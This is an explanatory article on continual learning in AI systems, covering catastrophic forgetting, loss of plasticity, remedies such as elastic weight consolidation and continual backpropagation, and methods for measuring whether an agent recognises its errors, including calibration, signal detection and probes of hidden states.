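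Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs a test in which an agent plays the opening of a game's campaign ten times. When the context reaches a set length, normally 250,000 tokens, the harness condenses it, and only the agent's notes reliably preserve specific details. As of September 2026, Epoch AI had found that raising this limit, which leaves more room for past experience, significantly helped only the Claude Fable models among those it tested.

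### Is a longer context enough?

Patel sets out the case that models may never need to update their weights on the job. People often say a new employee takes six months to become productive. If a model could hold six months of work in its context and learn from it well, it would get the same benefit without changing its weights. Training is inefficient, but a company pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. The important factor is how well the model learns within a session, and that has been improving.

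If the database agent took in 200,000 tokens a day, six months of work (125 working days) would come to 25 million tokens. Anthropic claims that Fable 5 stays focused across "millions of tokens", so having it read the whole history may be feasible. But at the launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a single reading would cost $250 before any discount for reusing earlier computation, which is expensive if the agent only needs to remember details such as which tables the engineer renamed.

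Patel doubts the case for several reasons. Models improve fastest in fields where a company can run thousands of identical attempts in a simulator, as it can with code. Nobody can replay an election or the growth of a business, so he questions whether training in simulators will teach a model to learn such things in context. He also objects that an ever-growing context doesn't scale, and that people compress what they learn, which helps them generalise. Finally, he argues that whatever a model learns on the job is wasted unless it gets back into the weights, where it could improve the model's work elsewhere.

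Continual Learning Bench provides evidence for both sides. Keeping the full history in context had the best average result, so plain context is a stronger competitor than its critics might expect. But it captured only a quarter of the headroom, on sequences of 12 to 120 problems, which are far shorter than six months' work. Asawa warns that tasks of this length may not have exposed the limits of context. A longer context window also wouldn't have corrected the sales agent's mistake, which came from misreading its two latest scores.

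The results support updating the weights less than they may seem to, because no system in the launch results did so. Full history beat several kinds of notes, but it was never compared with weight updates, which Patel prefers. His point about compression also needs a qualification, because compressing experience can destroy what was useful in it. The continuously updated memories scored up to 38 points lower than those made from a whole batch. Whether compression into weights avoids that problem depends on how neural networks behave when they keep training.

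Part of the disagreement is about what the agent has to learn. The names of one company's tables are useless to other customers and may change next month, so they belong in the context or a notes file, where an agent can easily correct them. Skill at investigating unfamiliar databases would be useful everywhere, and Patel's argument for updating the weights is most persuasive for skills like this. Continual Learning Bench mostly tests the first kind of learning, because its tasks reward knowledge of one environment.

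For that kind of learning, the main obstacle so far has been using experience well, more than storing enough of it. Epoch AI's result for the Fable models suggests this may be changing, as the optimists predict, although it comes from one family of models on one game. Asawa plans to add longer sequences and systems that update their weights, which would allow a direct comparison with fixed-weight systems.

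## Why do neural networks stop learning well, and can it be prevented?

A system could update its weights while people use it, instead of keeping notes. Developers rarely allow this, because a neural network that keeps training can fail in two ways. One is catastrophic forgetting, where the network loses old skills when it learns something new. The other is loss of plasticity, where it slowly loses the ability to learn anything new, which is a problem even if the old skills no longer matter. These failures have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

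### How new training overwrites an old skill

Suppose a tiny network predicts how many days an order takes to arrive. It has two weights:

$$\hat{y} = w_1 + w_2 f,$$

where $f$ is 1 for a foreign order and 0 for a domestic one. Domestic orders take one day and foreign orders take three.

The network first trains on domestic orders alone. The weight $w_1$ rises from 0 to 1, and $w_2$ stays at 0 because it has no effect on domestic orders. The network then trains on foreign orders alone. At first it predicts one day, two days too low. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Both weights affect this prediction equally, so both rise by 1, to $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$.

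The network now predicts foreign orders correctly, but it predicts two days for domestic ones. Weights of 1 and 2 would have fitted both. Training on foreign orders alone couldn't find those weights, because it included no domestic orders to produce an error when $w_1$ changed. Large networks spread each skill over many shared weights, so the same thing happens on a larger scale. Transformer reports that researchers first saw catastrophic forgetting in very small models more than 35 years ago, and that some evidence suggests it may be worse in larger language models.

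### Replay and elastic weight consolidation

One early remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training. If the trainer mixes domestic orders back in, the tiny network settles on weights of 1 and 2. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) accept in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that replay works, but object that the number of stored examples has to grow with the number of tasks.

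Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation, slows down learning on the weights that mattered most for the old task. After learning task A, the network trains on task B by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,\big(\theta_i - \theta^{*}_{A,i}\big)^2.$$

$\mathcal{L}_B$ is the error on task B, and $\theta^{*}_{A,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ at the end of task A. $F_i$ estimates how sensitive the network's performance on task A is to that weight, and $\lambda$ sets how much task A counts. Each weight behaves as if a spring tied it to its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to task A.

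For domestic orders, $F$ is 1 for $w_1$ and 0 for $w_2$. The penalty therefore holds $w_1$ at 1 and lets $w_2$ rise to 2, which fits both kinds of order. If both weights were penalized equally, with $\lambda$ set to 1 and an error term of half the squared error, the network would predict 1.67 days for domestic orders and 2.33 for foreign ones, and both predictions would be wrong.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern with handwritten digits. Each task shuffled the pixels of every image in its own fixed way. With plain training, the network forgot the first task. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved more of the first task but left little capacity for the second. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned both. The researchers also trained agents on ten Atari games, where human-level play earned one point per game, for a maximum of 10. Agents with plain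 training never scored above 1 in total, while agents with elastic weight consolidation learned several games. In a replication on digit tasks, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) also found that the method greatly reduced forgetting but slightly slowed the learning of new tasks.

### Protecting a rule that is no longer true

Suppose the courier changes its routes and domestic orders now take two days. The network should raise $w_1$ to 2, but the spring pulls it back towards 1. It settles at

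$$w_1 = \frac{2+\lambda}{1+\lambda},$$

which is 1.5 days if $\lambda$ is 1 and 1.2 days if $\lambda$ is 4. More orders won't help if the trainer averages the error over them, because the balance between the error and the penalty stays the same. Replay has a similar problem. If half of the domestic examples come from before the change, the network again predicts 1.5 days.

The digit tests can't reveal this weakness, because shuffling the pixels in a new way doesn't make the old labels false. The tests therefore rightly count any loss of old performance as a failure. Their tasks are examples of virtual drift, unlike the courier's new routes, which are real drift.

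An agent could remove the spring once it detected the change, but it would then have to work out which weights encode the outdated lesson. Even in the tiny network, $w_1$ affects the predictions for both domestic and foreign orders. If foreign orders still take three days, raising $w_1$ to 2 makes the network predict four days for them, unless $w_2$ falls from 2 to 1 at the same time. The correct update therefore also changes $w_2$, even though $w_2$ doesn't affect the prediction for domestic orders.

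### Two thousand tasks in a row

Loss of plasticity takes longer to appear. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on long sequences of tasks to see whether the networks could still learn the latest one.

| Test | What changed | Result with standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of ImageNet categories | A new pair for each of 2,000 tasks | Fell to about the level of a simple linear network |
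| CIFAR-100 images | Five more categories at a time, up to 100 | Ended 5% below a network retrained from scratch |
| Shuffled digits | A new shuffle for each of 800 tasks | Rose at first, then fell steadily |
| Simulated walking robot | Floor friction, every 2 million steps | Did well until the first change, then got worse and worse |

In the first test, a network might learn to tell cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each pair, the researchers trained it on 1,200 images, 250 times over, and then tested it on 200 others. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th. Each test covered only the current pair, and later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so neither forgetting nor difficulty can explain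 the drop.

Categories get harder to tell apart as their number grows, so for CIFAR-100 the researchers compared the network with one retrained from scratch on the same categories. Earlier training helped at first but became a disadvantage after 40 categories.

Of the four tests, only the robot test changed the rules of an environment. The ant-like robot had to relearn how to walk whenever the friction changed. It used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that developers also use to train language models on human feedback. In a second experiment the friction stayed constant, but the robot's performance still collapsed after improving for about 3 million steps. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode. A reinforcement-learning agent generates its own data by acting, so the data change as its behaviour changes, even in a fixed environment.

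### Dormant units, growing weights and lost diversity

The training method stayed the same from the first task to the last, so the cause must be in the weights, which start as small random numbers. Dohare and colleagues measured three changes that accompany the loss of plasticity.

Some units (artificial neurons) become dormant. A common type of unit adds up its weighted inputs, outputs the total if it is positive, and outputs zero otherwise. If the total is $0.5x - 2$ and $x$ always lies between 0 and 1, the output is always zero. Small changes to the unit's weights then don't affect the error, so gradient descent doesn't change them and the unit stays dormant. In the digit test, up to 25% of units became dormant over 800 tasks at one setting. With Adam, a widely used training method, the share levelled off at about 60%.

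The weights also grow. Large weights tend to make the error very sensitive to changes to them in some directions and hardly sensitive in others. A step small enough to be safe in the sensitive directions makes little progress in the rest, so learning slows.

Finally, the units become alike. One measure of their diversity is the effective rank,

$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big),$$

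where $p_k$ is the share of a layer's activity that lies along its $k$th independent direction. With four equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one direction has 97% and the others have 1% each, it is about 1.2, and the four units do little more than one unit could. That may be enough for the current task, but it gives the next task little to build on.

These three changes don't fully explain the problem. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made the loss of plasticity worse without noticeably worsening any of the three measures. Researchers have not settled on one cause. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites several other explanations, most of them about the curvature of the error surface, which is how the slope of the error changes as the weights move.

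### Continual backpropagation

Backpropagation is the usual way of calculating how each weight should change to reduce the error. It starts from random weights, but standard training adds no new ones later. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding a few throughout training. After each ordinary update, the algorithm does the following in every layer except the last:

1. It adds one to the age of each unit.
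2. It updates each unit's utility, a running average of how strongly the unit affects the next layer.
3. It counts the units older than a set age and multiplies that number by a very small replacement rate. It adds the result to a running total.
4. When the total passes 1, it picks the old enough unit with the lowest utility, gives it new random incoming weights, and sets its outgoing weights to zero.
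5. It resets that unit's age and utility to zero and subtracts 1 from the total.

If $h$ is the unit's output and $w_k$ are its outgoing weights, the utility is

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|.$$

The zero outgoing weights keep the new unit from disturbing what the network already does. They also give it a utility of zero, so without the age limit the algorithm would immediately replace it again. Replacement is rare. In the CIFAR-100 test, a layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of 0.00001 replaced one unit about every 200 updates.

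The algorithm had the best results in the ImageNet test and removed the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100. In the walking robot test, it also needed L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights. This penalty is much simpler than the algorithm and worked surprisingly well alone. On ImageNet, networks that used it kept improving over at least 5,000 tasks. On the shuffled digits, though, it only partly solved the problem, and in the robot with constant friction it made the weights so small that the agent couldn't settle on a good way of walking.

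Continual backpropagation isn't designed to preserve old skills. An example loses 95% of its influence on a unit's utility after 300 updates. A unit that responds only to foreign orders could therefore have low utility after a long run of domestic ones, and the algorithm might replace it before the next foreign order arrives.

It is also unclear how much loss of plasticity matters for large language models. Dohare and colleagues explain that a systematic study would be too expensive, because a single training run costs millions of dollars. In the digit test, larger networks lost less plasticity, although even the largest lost some. The researchers also note that the loss may not occur over a small number of tasks. It may therefore never matter for a model that its developer updates ten times, but it might for one that learns every working day.

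The usual way to avoid both failures is to discard the old network and train a new one on old and new data together. This works, but it is slow and expensive, and the new network can still learn outdated rules from the old data.

### When forgetting is the right response

All of these remedies treat the loss of an old skill as harm or ignore it. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that forgetting is harmful only if the agent would have used what it forgot. They define the aim of continual learning as the highest long-run average reward that an agent can earn with limited computation:

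$$\text{choose } \pi \text{ to maximise}\quad \liminf_{n\to\infty}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_n \mid \pi\,]}{n}\quad \text{within a fixed computing budget.}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's way of choosing actions and $R_n$ is its reward at step $n$. Under this measure, an agent loses nothing by forgetting a table name that will never appear again, and it gains if it uses the space for something else. The agent would score lower for forgetting the name on the most common test of continual learning, which measures accuracy on earlier tasks.

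Limited capacity can also make a fixed world look as if it is changing. Suppose a shop gets 100 orders a day for half the year and 200 a day for the other half, every year. An agent that can store both numbers and read a calendar learns this rule once, but an agent that can store only one number has to keep learning. If it always predicts 150, it is wrong by 50 every day. If it predicts the previous day's figure, it is wrong by 100 on two days a year and right on all the others. The second policy is much better, even though it forgets the old figure each time the order rate changes.

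This is the idea behind the big world hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the hypothesis is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. One of Dohare and colleagues' smaller tests was a world of this kind, in which a learner with five hidden units had to match the outputs of a fixed network with 100. The learner could never represent the whole rule, so it had to keep adjusting to whichever inputs were currently common. With standard training, it lost plasticity here too.

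Nobody knows in advance what will be useful again. Suppose the database agent would need eight queries to relearn the old table names, and there is a 10% chance that the engineer will restore them. Keeping the names saves 0.8 queries on average. If the same space could hold a fact that saves one query every day, the agent should forget the names. If the chance of restoration were 90% and the other fact saved only one query in total, the agent should keep them. The big world hypothesis explains why an agent must choose what to keep, but the choice depends on an estimate of how often old conditions return.

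The computing limit is also less strict for some kinds of knowledge. Keeping thousands of old table names in a file takes almost no resources, so the argument applies more to skills stored in the weights, where old and new lessons have to share the same units.

### Updating language models while they are in use

Developers can limit the damage from new training with a method that takes little computation. Transformer describes low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights. Removing the added weights restores the original model. LoRA suits small updates but can't handle large changes in skill. A related method, the sparse update, changes only a few of the existing weights. In the delivery example, changing only $w_2$ would have taught the network about foreign orders without harming its predictions for domestic ones. But after the courier's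 change, the same restriction would have stopped the network from correcting $w_1$. Sparse updates therefore depend on choosing the right weights, and after a rule change, those may be the most protected ones.

Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) proposes a model called Hope, in which different blocks of weights change at different speeds. Block $\ell$ collects its corrections and applies them once every $C^{(\ell)}$ steps. A fast block might change every ten steps and a slow one every thousand. If new data overwrite something in a fast block, a slower block may still hold it. The fast block can then recover it through its starting values, which are learned at a slower level.

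The researchers converted two Llama 3 models to this design and taught them to sort short texts into a growing number of categories, such as 150 kinds of customer request or 77 kinds of banking question. Hope beat in-context learning, elastic weight consolidation and a method with a separate learner. The researchers also tested it on learning to translate new languages one after another. These tasks add categories and languages while the old ones keep their meaning, so they don't test how Hope would handle a rule change. After such a change, the slow blocks might pass the old rule back to the fast blocks. That could be a drawback, but it would help if the old rule later returned.

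Hope's changing weights also didn't replace the ability to look back at the text. When a model had to find a long identifier in about 16,000 tokens, Hope succeeded 24.8% of the time, while an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, succeeded 40.8% of the time. A version of Hope that kept the transformer's attention mechanism, which can look back at every earlier token, scored 42.4%. Some of what Hope learns may not last, because in one variant a fast block returns to its starting values when its context ends, so it wouldn't retain what it learned for the next session.

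Titans, an earlier Google design, runs a small memory module beside a frozen main model. Transformer reports that the module updates its weights when something surprising happens. Surprise is a reasonable trigger, but because bad luck can also be surprising, such a module would still need a way to tell a changed rule from noise.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets a model direct its own training. Given new information, the model writes a "self-edit", which can restate the information as training examples and set details such as how strongly to train on them. Ordinary training on the self-edit then permanently changes the model's weights. The model learns to write good self-edits through reinforcement learning, with rewards based on how well the updated model performs. The researchers tested the method on absorbing new knowledge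 and on generalising from a few examples, and call it "a promising step". Neither task tests how the model handles unannounced rule changes. Somebody also has to score the updated model to set the reward. If the database agent were scored on questions written before the migration, it would be rewarded for self-edits that preserved the old layout.

Work from 2026 includes reinforcement learning during use, robots that correct themselves after deployment, and systems that combine several world models as they run. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) list these among other recent methods in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* and call them "minor variations over an overall rigid system". They are proposing an alternative, but their judgement fits the results for Hope and self-edits. Those results show that a model can add to what it knows, but leave open whether it can retract something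 it has learned.

### Learning from experience, or learning when to learn

Sutton and Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience instead of from human data. They want a system with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He sees continual learning as the ordinary kind of learning, since people and animals have no separate training phase.

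Their best evidence is the work on plasticity that Sutton co-authored. It shows that standard training breaks down over long sequences and that a small change to the algorithm can prevent this, at least in fairly small networks. Sequoia Capital also reports Sutton's claim that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2024 experiments don't establish that, because the ImageNet test never went back to old pairs, and in the CIFAR-100 test the researchers kept training on the old categories so that forgetting wouldn't affect the results.

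Dupoux, LeCun and Malik think current AI lacks a controller for learning. They divide learning between System A, which learns from observation, and System B, which learns by acting. Engineers now decide what data each system gets and when to switch between them. The proposed System M would make those decisions instead, using a few internal signals, such as prediction error and uncertainty, to choose what to learn from, when to explore and when to replay old memories. For the database agent, a run of prediction errors might lead System M to stop answering from memory, inspect the tables again and learn only from the new results. Elastic weight consolidation can't make this kind of decision, because its penalties on changing weights stay in place whatever happens.

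System M itself would stay fixed during the agent's life, much as evolution fixes some of an animal's instincts. An outer process would design it by simulating many agents from start to finish, scoring each life, and adjusting the starting design. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that this would take a great deal of computation, because each life provides only one data point and the process would need millions. They also describe a circular problem, because System M relies on error signals from Systems A and B, which can't learn properly without System M. They present a blueprint without experiments and think that fully autonomous learners of broad scope are "probably decades away".

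Dupoux and colleagues agree with Sutton and Javed that deployed models don't really learn, but the two groups disagree about simulation. Dupoux and colleagues need fast, varied simulators to produce System M. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" and believe that no simulator can match the world's complexity. A controller might still carry over from a simple simulated world to the real one if it learned only when to explore and when to rely on its memory, since those skills are more general than facts about any one world. Nobody has yet built a System M, so this remains a guess. Dupoux and colleagues suggest measuring how efficiently a System M switches between ways of learning in a changing environment, which would at least test the ability that matters after a rule change.

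The controller also raises a safety problem. The more freely a system decides what to learn, the harder it is to guarantee that it stays within its intended goals. Dupoux and colleagues suggest that people may need to audit System M and be able to constrain it.

### Did 2026 bring a solution?

Some researchers at Anthropic expected faster progress. The publication Transformer reports that in August 2025 Dario Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted it would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Dwarkesh Patel had argued in June 2025 that a solution was more than a few years away, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed that the problem was a major obstacle. The researcher Nathan Lambert thought it might not need a separate solution, because larger systems would eventually seem to learn the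 way people do.

By early October 2026, Douglas's prediction had not clearly come true, though the year wasn't over. If a solution has to update a frontier model's weights safely while customers use it, there was little public sign of one. Hope and self-edits are research results on added knowledge, not products that learn from each working day. If better use of notes and long contexts counts, the prediction looks closer to true, since newer models gained more from saved experience than older ones did. But even the best system in the first results from Continual Learning Bench fell far short of the possible improvement.

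The forecasts of "2026" and "decades" differ partly because they describe different goals. Douglas left "satisfying" undefined, whereas Dupoux and colleagues mean a machine that chooses its own data and learns as broadly as a child. A company might be satisfied with a database agent long before anyone builds such a machine, provided the agent can also unlearn the old table names.

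## How could one measure whether a system recognises that it is wrong?

The small network that predicted delivery times could correct its estimate for domestic orders without recognising that the old estimate was wrong. A database agent should be able to recognise when its world model or its reading of the goal is wrong, so that it can warn the manager, recheck old reports and stop relying on conclusions based on the mistake. A score can't show whether the agent has recognised its error.

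Suppose the engineer switches the Electronics price column from cents to dollars, and the agent's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. The agent may not have noticed anything, or it may have realised at once that something was wrong but not yet know what. Another agent's accuracy may stay at 90% only because nobody asked it about electronics that week.

### Four cases

Before the switch, the agent correctly divided Electronics prices by 100. After the switch, it may or may not say that its understanding is wrong, and it may or may not change what it does.

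| | Acts differently | Carries on as before |
|---|---|---|
| Says it is wrong | It reports that prices now seem to be in dollars and stops dividing by 100. | It reports that the totals look a hundred times too small, then divides the next ones by 100 too. |
| Says nothing | It moves to a summary table because that table is faster, and the table happens to hold correct totals. | It sends wrong totals every week without comment. |

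The agent that moved to the summary table got the right totals by luck, but to an observer it looks the same as an agent that noticed the change and didn't mention it. The agent that reports the change and adapts may only be repeating what the manager told it. The agent that says nothing and carries on as before may still have some trace of the change in its network's activity. An observer therefore needs more than one comment and one action to tell whether an agent has recognised its error.

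### What behaviour can show

After a rule change, an experimenter can count the steps until the agent abandons its old action, check whether it starts exploring again, and add up what the delay cost. If $r^*_t$ is the reward that an agent who knew the new rule would have earned at step $t$, and $r_t$ is what the agent did earn, the loss over the $n$ steps after the change is

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\,(r^*_t - r_t).$$

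These measures need a comparison with runs in which nothing changed. An agent that picks one of three tool groups at random on every turn will leave a broken group quickly, after 1.5 turns on average, but it will leave a working group just as quickly. Ye's set-shifting accuracy came with a control that could detect such random switching.

An agent can still pass the comparison by reflex. If it always tries another tool after a failure, it will respond to real changes, although it may have no world model that could be wrong. To tell reflex from recognition, an experimenter can check whether the agent also revisits related work that nobody has corrected. For example, if the manager rejects one Electronics total, an agent acting by reflex would change only that query, while one that understood the problem would also recheck last week's report, which used the same column.

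Exploration is better evidence when it is aimed at a suspected fault. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) let 517 people and five AI models explore, without a goal, 43 small grid worlds, and then tested what they had learned. Players could reset a world to its starting state. After a reset, people tended to repeat what they had done before it, which shows whether the same actions have the same result. The overlap between their actions before and after a reset averaged 0.637, compared with 0.188 to 0.360 for the models. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the worlds. The researchers think people were testing hypotheses, but caution that the link with better performance may not be causal.

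In one test, a rule changes partway through, and the player must identify the first step at which the change shows. An exact answer earns full marks, a late one earns partial marks, and a premature one earns nothing, so a player can't do well by claiming a change immediately. The models, all from 2025, scored below the human benchmark. Players knew beforehand that a rule would change, so the test measures whether they can find a change they expect. It is weaker evidence of whether they would suspect one unprompted.

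### Misses and false alarms

Suppose two agents can flag an episode as containing a rule change. Agent A flags 95% of the episodes with a change, but also 60% of those without one. Agent B flags 70% of the episodes with a change and 5% of those without one. Agent A misses fewer changes, but its flags are weaker evidence of a change because it raises so many false alarms.

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two conditions apart from the willingness to say "yes". It assumes that each episode gives the agent some amount of evidence for a change, and that this amount varies by chance along a bell curve. A real change shifts the curve upwards. The agent raises its flag when the evidence passes a threshold. The size of the shift, measured in standard deviations, is called d-prime:

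$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}).$$

The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes about 1.64. The results for the two agents are as follows.

$$d'_A = 1.64 - 0.25 \approx 1.4, \qquad d'_B = 0.52 - (-1.64) \approx 2.2.$$

B is better at telling changed episodes from unchanged ones. If it lowered its threshold until it caught 95% of the changes, as A does, it would raise false alarms in about 30% of unchanged episodes, half of A's rate. (This assumes that both bell curves have the same width.)

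The manager may still prefer A if a missed change does enough harm. Suppose one episode in ten contains a change. At the current thresholds, A's flags are then correct only 15% of the time, and B's are correct 61% of the time. A is the better choice only if a missed change does at least about 20 times as much harm as a false alarm.

Psychologists use the same method to study confidence. A confident right answer counts as a hit and a confident wrong answer as a false alarm. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that correlating confidence with accuracy can mislead, because the result also depends on a person's general tendency to answer one way.

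Many studies of AI systems report a related number, AUROC, which covers every possible threshold. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Under the bell-curve assumption, A's d-prime corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.84 and B's to about 0.94.

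### Admitting an error and carrying on

If an agent states a rule specifically enough, one can check the rule against what the agent does. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) represents a world model as a list of mechanisms, each with a condition and an effect. For the database agent, one mechanism might be "if the category is Electronics, the price column holds cents". An agent that gives up this rule should stop dividing by 100. But as AdaExploreBench showed, describing a change better doesn't always lead to better decisions.

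*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) measured how often the two differ. Its conversations use made-up words, so a model can't rely on facts from its training. In each conversation, the model is given some general rules, such as that things of one kind normally have a certain property, and is asked whether a particular thing has it. The model then gets new facts one at a time, some of which make that thing an exception. After each fact, it has to say whether the conclusion still holds, and whether the fact strengthened it, weakened it or made no difference.

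In August 2026, researchers reported on cases where a model had just accepted a conclusion and was then given a fact that defeated it. GPT-5-mini labelled 95.4% of these facts as weakening the conclusion, but correctly answered whether the conclusion still held only 20.3% of the time. It would label a fact as weakening the conclusion and, on the same turn, answer that the conclusion was true. Llama 3.1 70B did much the same, with 85.1% and 14.9%.

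GPT-5-mini handled supporting and defeating facts about equally well in problems about categories and the properties their members inherit, so the failure isn't a general inability to revise. In the problems described above, Qwen3-32B's accuracy was 67 points lower for defeating facts than for supporting ones, but this gap almost disappeared when the model could reason at length first. The study has no human results, so it can't show whether people would do better.

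In the grid worlds, Warrier and colleagues similarly found that models sometimes recognised in their reasoning that what they saw contradicted the rules they had learned, but still based their predictions on those rules. An agent that records its doubts only in its reasoning may therefore appear to have recognised an error long before its behaviour improves.

### Confidence and calibration

Stated confidence is easier to score than a stated rule. An agent is well calibrated if the things it calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. A common measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

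$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in group $b$ and $n$ is the total.

An agent can be well calibrated without being able to tell its successes from its failures. If it succeeds on 35% of its tasks and always reports 35% confidence, its calibration is perfect, but a user can't tell which answers to check. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) therefore measures the two abilities separately. Calibration still matters because users will misread badly calibrated confidence.

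In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured both abilities on 100 difficult programming tasks. One agent wrote a fix, then another agent built on the same model reviewed it and estimated the chance that it was correct. Some reviewers simply judged the fix, while others were told to look for bugs first.

| Model | Fixes that worked | Average estimate | AUROC | AUROC after looking for bugs |
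|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were far too confident, and their estimates barely separated good fixes from bad ones. With only 100 tasks, the differences between the last two columns could be due to chance.

The researchers also asked for estimates of success during the work. Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. Since 27% of its fixes worked, it went from overconfident to underconfident. But its confidence fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. An observer watching a single failing run might have concluded from the growing doubt that the agent was recognising its mistake.

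Training can improve such estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, when its confidence at each step matched the eventual outcome. On recorded runs in three simulated environments, the AUROC of its confidence rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Most of the gain came from identifying, from the first step, which tasks it would fail. The model was less able to distinguish failing from successful attempts at the same task. Recognising difficult kinds of task is useful, but it doesn't show that the model notices when an attempt has gone wrong.

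### Doubt about one answer and doubt about everything

Suppose the database agent is 95% confident in each of 40 answers. Its 5% doubt might come from occasional slips, in which case about two answers will be wrong, for unrelated reasons. Or it might come from a 5% chance that its notes on the database are out of date, which would make all 40 answers wrong. Over many such batches, the agent would be equally well calibrated in both cases.

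The chance that all 40 answers are right is 13% if each has an independent 5% chance of a slip, but 95% if the only risk is outdated notes. If the manager then finds one mistake, an agent that makes occasional slips can remain 95% confident in its next answer, but one whose notes are out of date should lose confidence in all its answers. A test of doubt about a world model should therefore check whether one failure lowers an agent's confidence in other answers that depend on the same belief.

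*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that good calibration at each step is weak evidence that a whole run will succeed. Multiplying the steps' confidences doesn't solve the problem, because every extra step lowers the product. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) replaced an agent's real confidences with random numbers and found that their product could still help identify failing runs, because it reflects the length of a run. The size of this effect varied between benchmarks.

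A belief that supports many others can also be harder to doubt. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) explains that a learner with great confidence in a high-level belief tends to treat failed predictions as noise. If the database agent is certain that Electronics prices are in cents, it may blame a strange total on a data-entry mistake. High stated confidence doesn't rule out this kind of error, since an agent with a misspecified model can be almost certain of a wrong hypothesis.

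### Reading a network's activity

An agent may register an error internally without reporting it or acting on it. Researchers look for signs of such errors with probes, which are simple models trained to predict something from a network's internal activity, or hidden states. Training a probe doesn't change the network.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes could recover both the answer a model was about to give to an arithmetic problem and the correct answer. Probes that combined this kind of information detected errors with 80% to 90% accuracy in the later layers. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) studied cases where a model chose the wrong item from about 50 candidates. In one setting, a probe recovered the right item 73.9% of the time, so the correct information was usually present in the network even though the model didn't use it.

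A probe can also pick up something other than an error. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used a probe to predict whether a model's code would be correct, based on the model's activity just before it started each of 444 programming tasks. The probe had an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a prediction from prompt length alone. The model hadn't written any code yet, so there was no error for it to recognise. The probe may have been detecting how difficult the task was.

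*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested the role of difficulty. Early in a model's reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions of correctness across different questions once the predictor accounted for each question's difficulty. They still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. Because difficulty is the same for every answer to a question, the same-question comparison is better evidence of an error signal.

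Much of what a probe finds may also be visible from outside. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first predicted errors from everything else they could measure, including the prompt, the text of the answer, the probabilities the model gave to its words and how consistent its repeated answers were. They then added hidden states and calculated

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}(\text{outside evidence} + \text{hidden states}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{outside evidence}).$$

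For Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was only 0.004 when the model had to recall cybersecurity identifiers, because outside evidence was already almost perfect and left little room for improvement. On multiple-choice questions, the gain was 0.039, even when the outside evidence included the model's full response.

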